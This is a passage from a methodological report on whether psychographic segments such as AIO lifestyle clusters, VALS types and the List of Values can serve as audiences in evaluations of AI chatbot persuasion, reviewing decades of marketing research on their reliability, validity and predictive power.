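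The case is an anonymous anecdote, though, and the survey that Yankelovich and Meer cite is not much stronger evidence. In 2004 Marakon Associates, a strategy consultancy where Meer was a partner, and the Economist Intelligence Unit questioned 200 senior executives of large companies. Of these, 59% said their company had carried out a major segmentation in the previous two years, but only 14% said they had got real value from it. If the 14% is a share of all 200 executives, it is 28 people, roughly a quarter of those whose companies had tried segmentation. The figures also cover segmentation of every kind, so they cannot show that psychographic segments did worse than others. Gallup, the polling company, is slightly less critical of segments based on general lifestyle and attitudes, calling their record "at best, mixed".

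This criticism is also hard to use against psychographic persuasion tests because Yankelovich and Meer mainly object to using psychographics to design products, set prices and choose markets. They consider it effective for strengthening brands, and they say that segmentation for advertising should produce groups that respond differently to a given message. Testing a chatbot's arguments is more like testing an advertisement than deciding whether to manufacture a new razor, so a segmented persuasion evaluation would need exactly those groups.

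However, advertisements built on psychographics can make people like a brand without getting them to buy it. Yankelovich and Meer give the example of a Miller Lite campaign featuring mud-wrestling supermodels, which made an impression on young men but did not increase sales. A later campaign increased sales by telling drinkers that the beer had fewer carbohydrates than Bud Light. Segments might likewise predict which messages people enjoy, or even which opinions they express, but not what they do. To find out, an evaluation that used segments would have to measure behaviour as well as attitudes.

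In *Market segmentation*, Wind and Bell judge any way of dividing an audience by whether the resulting groups respond differently to what the marketer does. They warn that groups based on age, sex or psychographic characteristics may not differ in this way, but they also list psychographics and lifestyle among the suitable ways to segment people for advertising decisions. Both claims can hold if psychographics sometimes predict responses to advertising and a company has to check each time.

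They also suggest forming segments from one kind of information and describing them with another. A company might group its customers by how they react to price changes, then look at the values and lifestyles of each group. Persuasion evaluators cannot easily copy this because they can record how a person's rating changed but not how much of the change the model caused. They therefore have to group people by something they can measure beforehand.

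Prior opinion is the most convenient trait for defining a test audience. Many experiments already record it, and it limits how far people can move: someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points. Measuring knowledge would take a few quiz questions, and political scientists have long suspected that knowledge affects how people respond to messages. Country is easy to record, but the Google DeepMind comparison left open whether it changes how persuasive a chatbot is.

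Values can still have a place in this approach when the decision involves them. Yankelovich and Meer arrange decisions by how much is at stake for the buyer:

- For minor purchases such as toiletries and snacks, they suggest looking at habits, impulsiveness and sensitivity to price.
- For cars and other expensive goods, they add status, self-image and lifestyle.
- For decisions such as where to live or which medical treatment to have, they recommend studying people's core values and beliefs, as far as these bear on the choice.

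A segmentation for retirement communities, for example, focused on older people who wanted to avoid becoming a burden on their families. A bank that wanted to attract wealthy customers asked about their financial sophistication and tolerance of risk. By the same logic, an evaluator studying persuasion about investments should measure appetite for risk, and one studying persuasion about care in old age should ask how people feel about depending on relatives. Both are psychological characteristics, but proponents of this view, unlike those who favor psychographic segments, doubt that a single typology can serve every topic.

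The drawback is that evaluators need new segments for each topic. Yankelovich and Meer recommend focusing a segmentation on one or two issues and redrawing it as soon as it loses its relevance. That is good advice for a company selling a product, but it suits a developer less well, because testing whether this year's model is more persuasive than last year's requires the same groups in both tests. Keeping a fixed set of questions for each topic would solve part of the problem, but a general typology would make it easier to compare results across topics, if it predicted anything about persuasion.

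### The ethics of testing vulnerable people

Dividing a test audience by vulnerability raises an ethical problem that dividing it by prior opinion or country does not, because an experiment that exploits vulnerable people comes close to the harm it is meant to prevent. Some vulnerabilities weaken people's ability to give informed consent or understand a debriefing. The stakes may also be higher for these participants. The European Commission notes that harm most people could bear may be significant for children, older people or people with disabilities.

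Supporters of including vulnerable people in experiments reply that these people already use the same chatbots as everyone else, without the ethics board, cap on losses or debriefing that an experiment would have. If developers test a model only on people who are hard to exploit, they may wrongly conclude that it is safe and learn about its effects on others from complaints. Excluding a group also makes it harder to design protections that work for it.

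This reply best justifies experiments that don't recruit people for their vulnerability. A large sample of adults will include many people who are over 65, disabled or short of money, and researchers can ask about these things before the experiment and report each group's results separately. They would still have to keep the risks low enough for the most vulnerable participants.

Researchers could also recruit a vulnerable group and try to persuade them of something that benefits them. A model might encourage older people to call their bank before sending money to a stranger. This would show whether the group is generally easier to persuade and whether tailoring makes a difference, but not how well a model could frighten the same people into handing over their savings. Openness to good advice may differ from susceptibility to threats.

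Regulators do not necessarily need that last experiment. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban on manipulative techniques can apply before any harm occurs if there is sufficient indication that harm is likely. Authorities can judge this from existing scientific knowledge and what they know about the system's real-life effects. Safer experiments could therefore provide useful, though indirect, evidence. Children remain the hardest case because results from adults may not carry over to them.

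### Where the views disagree about facts

Ethics and law can rule out some audiences, but the choice between the rest depends largely on questions that researchers can answer with data:

- **Do the segments hold together?** If people land in a different segment when they answer the same questionnaire a few months later, nobody can use the segments to compare successive models.
- **Do messages written for a segment beat the best generic message?** Coppock's findings suggest that any gain will usually be small, while researchers on psychological targeting expect a worthwhile one, at least when the profile captures people's motives.
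- **Do values and lifestyle predict how people respond once an evaluator knows their prior opinion, knowledge and demographics?** If they don't, a few questions about the topic will do the same job at a lower cost.
- **How many participants would it take to detect the difference?** A real gain from tailoring is of little use to an evaluator who cannot recruit enough people to measure it.
- **Can simulated people stand in for the members of a segment?** If they respond as the real members do, most of the objection about cost disappears, along with much of the ethical one.

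## AIO questionnaires and whether their segments hold up

By the mid-1970s, marketers usually sorted people by lifestyle using questionnaires about their activities, interests and opinions (AIO). The marketing researchers William Wells and Douglas Tigert did much to establish this method with a 1971 article. Evaluators could still use it to build psychographic segments today, since it needs only a questionnaire and ordinary statistical software.

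### From questionnaire to segment

An AIO study starts with a long list of statements about what people do (activities), what holds their attention (interests), and how they view themselves and the world (opinions). Survey companies still write such statements. Vividata's *Psychographic Statements* (2022) includes "I make a conscious effort to recycle", "I like to reward myself with a snack" and "Drinking Is Part Of My Lifestyle".

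Researchers have no theory to guide which statements they write. Chaplin (1992), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Contribution of Psychographic Measures as Descriptor Variables*, reports that Wells and Tigert drew theirs from hunches, reading, conversations with friends, "head scratching" and daydreaming, among other sources. Researchers rarely know in advance what will matter, so many include a large number of statements and see what they find.

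Participants then rate how much they agree with each statement, often from 1 (definitely disagree) to 5 (definitely agree). With 100 statements and 1,000 participants, this gives 100,000 ratings, which analysts usually simplify in two steps.

The first is factor analysis, which groups statements that a person tends to answer in similar ways. Suppose people who say they hunt for bargains also tend to say they compare prices and save coupons, but none of these answers is related to whether they go to parties. Factor analysis would treat the first three statements as signs of one underlying dimension, or factor, which the analyst might call thrift. A statement's loading measures how closely it is related to the factor. The analyst can then replace a person's three answers with a single thrift score. The analyst has to interpret each factor and decide how many to keep.

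The second step is cluster analysis, which groups people with similar scores, instead of grouping statements. Some researchers use Q factor analysis here, which looks for people with similar patterns of answers. The analyst usually has to choose the number of groups, then names each one based on its average scores. A group with high scores for thrift and home life might become the "careful homemakers", even though some of its members are neither thrifty nor interested in home life.

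### How the analyst's choices change the segments

An invented example with six people shows how much depends on these choices. The scores run from 1 to 6.

| Person | Thrift | Involvement in local life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | 6 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 |
| Cara | 3 | 6 |
| Dev | 4 | 1 |
| Ella | 6 | 6 |
| Finn | 6 | 1 |

K-means, a common clustering method, groups people to minimize the squared distances between each person and their group's average. It gives the following results for these six people.

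| Questions in the analysis | Number of groups | Who belongs together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thrift | 2 | Ana, Ben, Cara / Dev, Ella, Finn |
| Thrift | 3 | Ana, Ben / Cara, Dev / Ella, Finn |
| Thrift and local life | 2 | Ana, Cara, Ella / Ben, Dev, Finn |
| Thrift, a second thrift question with the same answers, and local life | 2 | Ana, Ben, Cara / Dev, Ella, Finn |

Cara and Dev are in different segments when the analyst asks for two groups based on thrift, but in the same segment when the analyst asks for three. Adding a question about local life separates Ana from Ben, and adding a second question about thrift puts them back in the same segment. Nobody's answers changed, and none of the four analyses contains a mistake.

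Factor analysis would prevent the last of these changes by combining the two thrift questions into one score. But the analyst would still have to decide whether to include local life in the questionnaire.

Cluster analysis produces groups even when the data contain no natural ones. If people were spread evenly from very thrifty to very extravagant, k-means would still divide them into as many segments as the analyst chose. The differences in thrift would be real, but the borders between segments would be arbitrary. Someone just inside a border would have more in common with a person just across it than with people at the far end of their own segment.

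### General lifestyles and particular products

AIO statements can describe someone's life in general or their relationship to one product. "I like parties" is a general statement, while "I serve wine when friends visit" is specific to wine. General statements suit a typology meant to work for many topics, and researchers can repeat them for years to follow trends. But segments based on them may have little to do with a particular study's topic.

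Weisenberger (1977), in *Generalized Market Segments*, tested whether general segments predict which products people use. Women from clubs and civic organisations around Terre Haute, Indiana, rated 75 AIO statements and reported how often they used various kinds of soft drink, breakfast cereal, bath soap and pain reliever. Weisenberger reduced the statements to a few scales and clustered the women on their scores. The segments had quite different lifestyles but hardly differed in which products they used.

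The sample was not random, and soap and cereal are a hard test because most people give them little thought. Still, the result is consistent with that of HomeAirCo, whose customers were spread evenly across its segments. Clustering guarantees that segments will differ on the questions used to define them, so a vivid contrast between two segments' lifestyles is not evidence that they differ in anything else.

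The researcher Michel Zins made a more direct comparison and found a similar result. He tested whether people grouped together by general statements would also be grouped together by product-specific ones. They were not, and the two sets of segments did not match in their choice of brands either. By 1978 Tigert, who had helped to pioneer the general approach, had largely given up on lifestyle clusters. He said there was "no such thing as an Eleanor or Candice", referring to two types from a well-known typology.

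Product-specific questions have worked better. Chaplin studied buyers of fresh mushrooms in South Africa, using more than 400 interviews on topics such as cooking, shopping habits and beliefs about mushrooms. Nine psychographic variables helped to distinguish heavy buyers from light ones. Together with demographic and behavioural variables, they explained more than 75% of the variation between the two groups. The psychographic variables added to what the others explained, but the combined figure doesn't show how much they contributed by themselves.

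Very specific questions can produce obvious results. A study might find that people who visit ski resorts enjoy outdoor sports in cold weather, which would not help a resort much. In a persuasion evaluation, agreement with a statement such as "the government should tax the rich more" might predict how people respond to a message about taxes, but mainly because it measures their prior opinion, which many evaluations already record.

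### Do people stay in the same segment?

Wells, by then at the advertising agency Needham, Harper & Steers, critically reviewed the field and found 32 definitions of psychographics in 24 articles (Wells, 1975). He presented case histories of five ways of using psychographics, from describing the buyers of a single product to dividing up a whole population. In a well-known example from the period, Ford successfully relaunched the Pinto, a small car, after studying what potential buyers were like.

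Wells judged some homemade psychographic measures reliable enough to support fairly strong relationships with behaviour, and others so unreliable that they severely limited prediction. The reliability of whole segments was a separate problem, which depended on the number of questions, the sample size, the number of segments and the clustering method.

Tigert ran one of the few early tests of whether people give the same answers twice. Housewives in Lafayette, Indiana, answered 150 AIO questions in October 1965 and again in April 1966. For about half the questions, the correlation between the two sets of answers was at least 0.60, where 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same position relative to everyone else. Scores that combined several questions were more reliable than single questions. Lasting traits such as interest in fashion were also steadier than narrower ones such as willingness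 to try new brands.

A correlation of 0.60 is rather low for sorting people into groups. If a researcher divides people into a high half and a low half on a trait with that reliability, and the scores follow a bell curve, about 30% of people will be in the other half when they retake the test. If the researcher forms four segments from two unrelated traits of this kind, about half of participants will change segment. Even with a reliability of 0.80, more than a third would. An evaluator comparing successive models would face an interval of about six months, similar to Tigert's.

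Thomas Kinnear and James Taylor published a particularly damaging test of segments in 1976. According to Chaplin, they repeated two earlier studies and found much the same relationships between psychographic measures and behaviour. But when they formed segments with Q factor analysis and several clustering methods, the segments had little in common with those of an earlier study in either size or membership. When they split their sample in half and applied the same clustering method to each half, they again got very different segments. They warned that a marketer who ran only one cluster analysis "easily could be fooled".

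These two findings are compatible. The relationship between thrift and buying the cheapest petrol can be the same in every sample because it involves only two measurements. A segment depends on every question in the analysis and on where the boundaries between segments are drawn, so small changes in the data can move many people into different segments. An evaluator who thinks thrift matters would therefore do better to report how persuasion varies with thrift scores than to sort people into lifestyle types first.

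Fenwick, Schellinck and Kendall (1983), in *Assessing the Reliability of Psychographic Analyses*, proposed using the jackknife to check whether the factors are stable. The jackknife repeats an analysis, leaving out a different part of the data each time. With 100 participants, for instance, an analyst could run the factor analysis ten times, leaving out a different ten people each time. If the loading of "I compare prices" on the thrift factor stays close to 0.6 throughout, the result does not depend on a handful of people, but if it swings between 0.2 and 0.8, the analyst should not rely much on it.

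The method works with small samples and any type of factor analysis, which makes it practical for an evaluator with a homemade questionnaire. But it measures only how much the results depend on who happened to take part. It can't show whether the same people would give the same answers in six months, and the clusters may be unstable even if the factors are stable.

### Do the questions measure what they are supposed to?

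A questionnaire can be reliable without being valid. For example, people might describe themselves as adventurous every time a researcher asks but never do anything adventurous. Wells warned that psychographic measures could be fairly free of random error yet "so full of irrelevancies and biases" that conclusions based on them were wrong.

John Lastovicka reviewed the evidence on the validity of lifestyle traits in 1982 and found little. He identified 14 published studies that gave any information on validity, ten of which also estimated reliability. Most did little more than check that the questions looked appropriate. Lastovicka concluded that the field had a tradition of "weakly validated" traits and measures. Alvin Burns and Mary Carolyn Harrison's *A Test of the Reliability of Psychographics* (1979) was among the 14, but Lastovicka thought it had not used the best available measure of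 reliability. He called for new studies to test the validity of the proposed traits one at a time.

He also criticised the field's reliance on what people say about themselves. If a questionnaire has five questions about thrift, a respondent's answers may agree because she is thrifty or because she likes to think of herself as thrifty. Researchers can separate these explanations by measuring her thrift another way, such as from her receipts. Her self-image might also be useful in a persuasion evaluation, since a message can appeal to it, but the evaluator would need to know which one the questionnaire had measured.

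Later assessments were less negative. Edris and Meidan (1990), in *On the Reliability of Psychographic Research*, reviewed how researchers had dealt with reliability and saw "encouraging signs". *Evaluating The Measurement Validity Of Lifestyle Typologies* tested a typology built around drinking and driving on 100 men aged 18 to 24, using a standard questionnaire and two ways of coding interviews in the men's homes. The results suggested that all three methods identified the same types. So a typology can be validated, at least when its subject is narrow.

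The usefulness of psychographics depends only partly on its accuracy. Vacek (1976), in *Psychographics*, concluded that marketers had applied it successfully despite weaknesses in its questionnaires, reliability and validity. Wells likewise credited it with improving knowledge of topics such as opinion leadership and shopping, and with the potential to track social change. A copywriter can get a good idea from an inaccurate portrait of a customer, and the success of the resulting advertisement will test that idea. An evaluator who publishes a number for each segment has no such later test, because the number is the final result.

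### Small correlations and large groups

Researchers usually check whether a trait predicts behaviour by calculating the correlation between them. In one review, Wells called the typical correlations "shockingly small". He later reported that they were around 0.2 when researchers had no good reason to expect a relationship, around 0.3 when the psychographic measures were more relevant, and as high as 0.5 or 0.6 when researchers combined several relevant traits in one analysis.

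Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that it accounts for, so a correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% and one of 0.3 for 9%. The combined analyses accounted for much more, 25% to 36%, but an analysis with many traits will fit some of the random quirks of its sample, so its results need to be checked on new people.

Defenders of lifestyle research reply that marketers need only groups that differ on average, not predictions about each person, and that a small correlation can produce such groups. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with spending on a product, both follow a bell curve, and the top 10% of spenders count as heavy buyers. About 15% of people in the top fifth on the trait will be heavy buyers, compared with about 6% of those in the bottom fifth. An advertiser who can reach the top fifth instead of the bottom fifth will find more than twice as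 many heavy buyers for the same money, even though the trait is almost useless for predicting any one person's spending.

Noisy measurements can also make correlations small. If a trait and a behaviour have a true correlation of 0.4, but the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.6 and a single record of the behaviour has a reliability of 0.5, the expected observed correlation is only about 0.22. Recording the behaviour several times would bring it closer to 0.4.

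The defenders' arithmetic is right, and it also applies to persuasion. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. If its true effect on individuals had a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure) and a trait had a correlation of 0.2 with that effect, the average effect would be about 12.2 points in the top fifth of scorers on the trait and 6.6 in the bottom fifth. A developer would want to know about a gap that large.

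There are two reasons to expect a smaller difference between actual AIO segments. First, comparing the top and bottom fifths leaves out the 60% of people in between. If the evaluator splits everyone into two halves instead, the averages become 11.0 and 7.8. Second, lifestyle clusters mix the trait that matters with many that don't, so the difference between them would usually be even smaller.

The second and more fundamental reason is that the correlations Wells reported are between traits and what people buy or do. Keen campaigners may sign more petitions without being easier to persuade, so an evaluator can't infer from these correlations whether any of the traits predicts persuasion.

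### What an evaluator would inherit

AIO research offers evaluators a method and a large stock of statements, but no standard questionnaire. Two laboratories could each report that "traditionalists" are unusually easy to persuade while using different questions, numbers of segments and segment boundaries. If their results disagreed, readers couldn't tell whether the difference came from the language models or from how each laboratory defined traditionalists.

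An evaluator could avoid part of this problem by running the cluster analysis once, publishing the questions and scoring rule, and assigning all later participants to the original segments. Fixing the rule would keep the definitions the same from year to year, though it would not make the segments more meaningful. It would also be worth giving some participants the questionnaire again after a few months and repeating the original analysis on two halves of the sample.

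The questionnaire's length is also a practical obstacle. At five seconds per statement, 150 statements take 12 and a half minutes, longer than the nine minutes that participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues spent talking with the chatbot. An evaluator could use 15 statements instead, but would then have only a few answers to measure each trait and would put more people in the wrong segment.

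## VALS and the tests of its validity

AIO questionnaires differ between studies, but every buyer of VALS gets the same types and scoring rule, so VALS is the obvious candidate for an evaluator who wants ready-made psychographic segments.

### The nine types of 1978

Arnold Mitchell, a futurist at SRI, wanted to explain why American society had fragmented in the 1960s and what this meant for the economy. According to *The Framework*, a guide from the company that later owned VALS, marketers liked the work and encouraged him to turn it into a tool for them.

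Mitchell drew on two theories. The psychologist Abraham Maslow held that people turn to belonging, esteem and self-fulfilment once they have met basic needs such as food and safety. The sociologist David Riesman distinguished people who follow their own values from people who take their cues from others. VALS put the poorest people, whose needs left them little choice, at the bottom. It placed "outer-directed" people, who live by what others will think, and "inner-directed" people, who live by private values, above them. A few people at the top combined the two.

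SRI based its scoring on a 1980 survey of 1,635 Americans and their partners, and ran another in October 1981. The descriptions and the 1981 shares below come from an SRI report excerpted in Context Institute's *SRI's Values and Lifestyle Program* (1983).

| Group | Type | Description | Adults, 1980 | Adults, 1981 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Need-driven | Survivor | Very poor, often old, despairing | 4% | 4% |
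| Need-driven | Sustainer | Poor, angry, determined to get ahead | 7% | 7% |
| Outer-directed | Belonger | Conventional, keen to fit in | 35% | 39% |
| Outer-directed | Emulator | Ambitious, status-conscious, distrustful | 9% | 8% |
| Outer-directed | Achiever | Affluent, hard-working, materialistic | 22% | 20% |
| Inner-directed | I-Am-Me | Young, impulsive, fiercely individualistic | 5% | 3% |
| Inner-directed | Experiential | Eager for direct experience | 7% | 6% |
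| Inner-directed | Societally Conscious | Committed to causes, often frugal | 9% | 11% |
| Combined | Integrated | Mature, able to see many sides of an issue | 2% | 2% |

SRI thought the economy explained the changes. It argued that in hard times people stop showing off and return to the safety of family, church and tradition, so there are fewer Emulators and I-Am-Mes and more Belongers. That may be right, but a change of four percentage points is close to the largest that chance alone would usually produce between two samples of about 1,600.

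If the changes were real, at least 6% of adults moved to a different type in about 18 months, and the figure could be much higher because moves in opposite directions cancel out. Such movement was consistent with SRI's account, which described the types as stages of growth and said they were "not fixed and immutable". But it would make it harder to compare this year's language model with last year's, because a recession between the two tests could change who counts as a Belonger.

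The original types also implied a judgement about people's worth, because SRI ranked them by psychological maturity. It placed Belongers below Achievers and compared the Integrateds to Lincoln and Einstein. If an evaluator reported that Belongers were the easiest to persuade, the result would seem to confirm SRI's theory that they were less mature, whatever its actual cause.

### The 1989 rebuild

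*The Framework* acknowledges that, by the late 1980s, the first version's ability to predict consumer behaviour "was weakening as attitudes evolved". A team from SRI, Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley built a replacement between 1986 and 1989. They concluded that personality is more stable than shared values and beliefs, and that differences between individuals affect purchases more directly than social trends do. Despite its name, Values and Lifestyles has therefore relied mainly on personality traits and demographics since. SRI called the new version VALS 2 until 1991, then went back to the better-known name, VALS.

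The rebuilt system has two dimensions. The first is a person's primary motivation:

- People motivated by ideals decide by knowledge or principle, and look for things like quality and integrity.
- People motivated by achievement want a clear social position and the approval of a group they value.
- People motivated by self-expression want activity, excitement and independence from social control.

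The second dimension, resources, combines demographics with traits such as energy, self-confidence, novelty seeking, impulsiveness and vanity. People with more resources can act on their motivation more freely.

| Primary motivation | High resources | Low resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideals | Thinkers: reflective, informed | Believers: traditional, loyal to familiar brands |
| Achievement | Achievers: focused on career and family | Strivers: trendy, short of spending money |
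| Self-expression | Experiencers: impulsive, drawn to the new | Makers: practical, self-sufficient |

The other two types are outside this grid. Innovators have so many resources that they show all three motivations, while Survivors have so few that they show none. Both versions of VALS include types called Achievers and Survivors, but with different definitions, so a finding about Achievers from 1985 may not apply to people given that label now.

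SRI Consulting Business Intelligence's *Bringing Futures into Focus* (2002), a sales brochure, says that knowledge gained from VALS will stay valid from year to year because personality traits are stable. *The Framework* adds that the system had remained stable for 15 years, which it calls "testimony to the theories of the development team". The system's stability is weak evidence that the knowledge stays valid, because a company can keep the same eight segments while people move between them. Measuring how many people move would require giving the same people the questionnaire twice.

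Even if personality never changes, losing a job or finishing a degree could also change someone's type, because demographics help to determine a person's resources.

### How a person gets a type

Each person answers a questionnaire about their attitudes and circumstances, and a formula turns the answers into a type. *What's your VALS profile?*, a Cengage teaching exercise, quotes SRI's description of the system as sorting American adults into "mutually exclusive groups based on their psychology and several key demographics". Everybody therefore gets one main type, though the online survey also reports a secondary one. *VALS Survey*, a critical blog post, reports that its writer took the survey and got Innovator as the main type.

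The VALS scoring formula is secret, so outsiders cannot see how much each answer counts or tell whether a Thinker differs from a Believer mostly in outlook or mostly in income and education. They also cannot work out how close someone was to the border between two segments, or score an old dataset that contains similar questions. If the owner adjusts the formula, outsiders may not know that two sets of results are no longer comparable.

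A researcher could learn a little about how stated income affects the assigned VALS type by filling in the online survey many times and changing only that answer. But MERLOT, a library that reviews teaching materials, describes the VALS website as a sample of the instrument, so the results might not show how the full commercial version works.

The types could be valid even though the scoring is secret. Because one organisation controls the scoring, two laboratories that both bought VALS could be sure they meant the same thing by "Strivers". However, a laboratory without a licence could not repeat their work, and readers would have to trust the vendor on how reliably the questionnaire sorts people.

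In 2002, the vendor of VALS was SRI Consulting Business Intelligence, an employee-owned spin-off from SRI. The business now trades as Strategic Business Insights. According to SRI International's *VALS™ market research*, leading advertising agencies and consumer product makers still use the system.

### Do the types describe people?

Supporters of VALS can make three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that its types describe real differences between people, that the types predict what people buy, and that the types predict how people respond to a message.

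Researchers check a description by measuring the same thing in more than one way. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with different measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of other traits. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined the two checks in a method that measures several traits in several ways and compares all the correlations.

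Suppose researchers score people on how much they resemble Achievers and how much they resemble Belongers, first with a questionnaire and then in an interview. These invented correlations show a good result and a bad one.

| Scores compared | Good result | Bad result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Achiever by questionnaire and Achiever by interview | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Achiever by questionnaire and Belonger by interview | 0.1 | 0.3 |
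| Achiever by questionnaire and Belonger by questionnaire | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In a bad result, the questionnaire's Achiever score correlates as strongly with the interviewer's Belonger rating as with the interviewer's Achiever rating. The questionnaire's Achiever and Belonger scores correlate most strongly with each other, perhaps because some people tick "agree" to nearly everything. The questionnaire would then measure this answering habit more than people's way of life.

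John Lastovicka, John Murry and Erich Joachimsthaler applied this approach to VALS in 1990. In *Evaluating The Measurement Validity Of Lifestyle Typologies*, they used a questionnaire and two codings of home interviews to measure VALS and Lastovicka's own drinking-and-driving typology. The interviews included open-ended questions and projective tasks, in which people reveal something about themselves by responding to ambiguous material.

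The researchers also compared two accounts of how a method distorts results. In the additive account, a questionnaire raises the correlations between all its scores by a similar amount. In the multiplicative account, it magnifies existing correlations, so related traits look much more alike while unrelated ones stay unrelated. The choice of account affects how much of the agreement between two scores a researcher should attribute to the method.

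One typology concerns only drinking and driving, while VALS is meant to sort the whole adult population by general outlook, which is much harder. Evidence that the first is valid would therefore be little reason to think that VALS is valid.

### Do the types predict what people buy?

The main rival to VALS in the 1980s was the List of Values, a short, public questionnaire that Lynn Kahle and colleagues developed. People rank or rate nine values by their importance in daily life: self-respect, security, warm relationships, accomplishment, self-fulfilment, belonging, being well respected, fun and enjoyment, and excitement. Their top value determines their segment.

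An evaluator could add these nine items to almost any experiment at no cost, and anyone could check the scoring. But someone who rates security and self-respect equally highest has no obvious segment, and ranking the values instead forces a choice that may be close to arbitrary. Kahle and Kennedy (1988), in *Using the List of Values (LOV) to Understand Consumers*, recommended the list for market segmentation.

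*Alternative Measurement Approaches to Consumer Values* (Kahle, Beatty and Homer, 1986) compared VALS with the List of Values. The researchers had a stake in the outcome because the List of Values was largely their own work. *On Comparing Alternative Segmentation Schemes* (Novak and MacEvoy, 1990) partly repeated the comparison, then examined how standard demographic variables affected both systems. MacEvoy, however, had a connection to VALS, having worked on it at SRI.

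Comparing two psychographic systems can only show which is better, and both may be poor. Including demographics in the comparison makes the test more useful because the original VALS types differed so much in age, income and ethnicity. According to Context Institute, the median age was 26 for Experientials and 38 for the Societally Conscious, while 24% of Emulators but only 5% of Achievers came from minorities. If Experientials buy more concert tickets than Belongers, it may be entirely because they are younger.

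Suppose demographics alone account for 10% of the variation in how much people spend on something, VALS alone accounts for 9%, and the two together account for 11%. VALS then adds only one percentage point to what demographics explain. That added point matters more to an evaluator than the 9%, because most experiments collect basic demographics anyway.

Kahle's group also examined VALS outside the United States, and *Problems with VALS in International Marketing Research* (Beatty, Homer and Kahle, 1988) criticised it as too specific to American culture. This is unsurprising, since SRI built VALS to explain the United States and calibrated it on Americans. *Adaptive methods for creating consumer lifestyle models* notes that AIO, VALS and the List of Values were all designed for the US market and often need changes elsewhere. The types in *The Framework* cover only English-speaking adults in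 the United States, so they would not have suited the British and Indian participants in Google DeepMind's manipulation study.

All four studies concern the nine-type version of VALS, which SRI had already replaced when the last two appeared in 1990. They are therefore poor evidence for or against the eight-type version sold today. That version has different types, a different theory and a different scoring formula, so it needs to be tested separately.

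*Predicting consumer behavior and media preferences* (Sandy, Gosling and Durant, 2013) is the nearest thing to a large test of the central idea behind VALS, though it did not use VALS. It compared how well personality traits and demographics predicted choices ranging from mobile phones and lottery tickets to newspapers and television programmes, using data from more than 45,000 people. Both explained "surprisingly small amounts of variance".

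Demographics were more useful for predicting electronic purchases, and personality was more useful for predicting choices of television programmes, so the researchers recommend using both. This supports SRI's view that psychology adds something to demographics, at least for some behaviour, but not the unqualified claim in *Adaptive methods for creating consumer lifestyle models* that lifestyle segments forecast behaviour more accurately than demographic ones.

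### How much a low figure counts against a segment

Marketing researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether small amounts of explained variance matter. The usual measure is R², the share of variation in an outcome that a model explains. *Evaluating Market Segmentation Studies* reports that values of 0.01 and 0.02 were common, but argues that a good model can have a low or even zero R² because individual purchases are so erratic.

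Suppose half of all households buy an average of 0.8 boxes of cereal a week, the other half buy 1.2, and a researcher knows which half each household belongs to. If purchases vary randomly around those averages (following a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events), that knowledge accounts for only about 4% of the variation in one week's purchases. Over 50 weeks, much of the randomness averages out, and it accounts for about 67%.

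*Criteria for Market Segmentation Studies* replies that this excuse is only partly valid. It calculates that a correctly specified model should usually reach an R² above roughly 0.5, far higher than most studies reported, and concludes that many of them used the wrong model. It also shows how to use short records to estimate how well a prediction matches someone's long-run average.

Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on the length of the record. A low R² is a bad sign for a segment if it covers a year's shopping, but weak evidence if it covers only a week's. Persuasion experiments usually record one change of opinion per person, which makes them closer to the single week, so evaluators should judge segments by the difference in their average effects rather than by R².

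### Do the types predict response to a message?

None of the studies above tested this claim, which is the one that matters for a persuasion evaluation. They measured what people are like and what they buy, but did not randomly assign messages to people of different types.

The vendor, SRI Consulting Business Intelligence, offers success stories instead. According to its brochure, a cruise company designed mailings for the consumers most interested in its tours and increased reservations by 400%. A car manufacturer repositioned its products with the help of VALS, and its advertising increased sales by 60% in six months. Neither story has a control group, so the gains may have come from a better product, a bigger advertising budget or a growing economy. The vendor also has little reason to publish its failures.

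An electric utility in the brochure came closest to testing tailoring. It developed separate strategies for two segments, mailed them to postcodes where each segment was common, and reported a 25% rise in participation in its energy-saving programme. The utility could have made this an experiment by sending its best generic letter to a random half of those postcodes instead. The difference in participation would have been the gain from tailoring, at least for letters sent to neighbourhoods where many residents belonged to other segments.

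The descriptions of the types suggest some predictions. An appeal to tradition should work better on Believers than on Experiencers, and an argument about durability should work better on Thinkers than on Strivers. *The Framework* calls Innovators the most receptive to new ideas, so a generic message in favour of something new might persuade them most. But Innovators are also sophisticated and sure of themselves, which could make them quicker to notice flaws in a chatbot's argument, so their profile is consistent with either result.

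## Whether segment-tailored messages worked before language models

A researcher can easily design a test of whether an appeal to tradition works better on Believers than on Experiencers. The researcher writes one message for each segment and a good generic one, shows them at random to people in both segments, and compares the results. Advertisers have had the questionnaires and copywriters to do this since the 1970s, but they mostly used lifestyle research for other things.

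### What advertisers did with lifestyle research

Some marketers used psychographics to decide where to advertise. A coffee company that knows which magazines coffee drinkers read can buy space in them. Without that information, it has to describe a typical coffee drinker and look for magazines whose readers fit the description. Cannon and Merz (1980), in *A new role for psychographics in media selection*, compared the two approaches for 20 kinds of product. For each product, they chose the 25 most efficient places to advertise, first directly from data on who used it and then from psychographic descriptions of the users, based on how people saw themselves and how they shopped. The indirect choices lost 65% of the efficiency of the direct ones. Psychographic descriptions did no better than demographic ones, although Cannon and Merz thought psychographics could usefully supplement demographics.

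Lifestyle research also gave copywriters a picture of the customer. In *Operant Attitude Segmentation and Marketing Decisions*, Mauldin, Sutherland and Hofmeister (1978) describe how a bank in Lansing, Michigan, used a related method to name its new cash machines. They interviewed 25 adults and turned the comments into 30 statements about banking, which 386 customers rated. They identified two segments among a random sample of 96 of these customers. "Hurried Depositors", 75% of the sample, wanted to get in and out of the bank quickly. "Interpersonal Depositors", 11%, liked friendly tellers and distrusted machines.

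The bank called its system ReadyTeller. "Ready" appealed to people who hated queues, while "Teller" made the machine sound more human, partly for the Interpersonal Depositors. The bank used its segments to write a better generic message, one that suited the majority without putting off the minority. If segments can improve generic messages, it is harder for tailored messages to outperform them.

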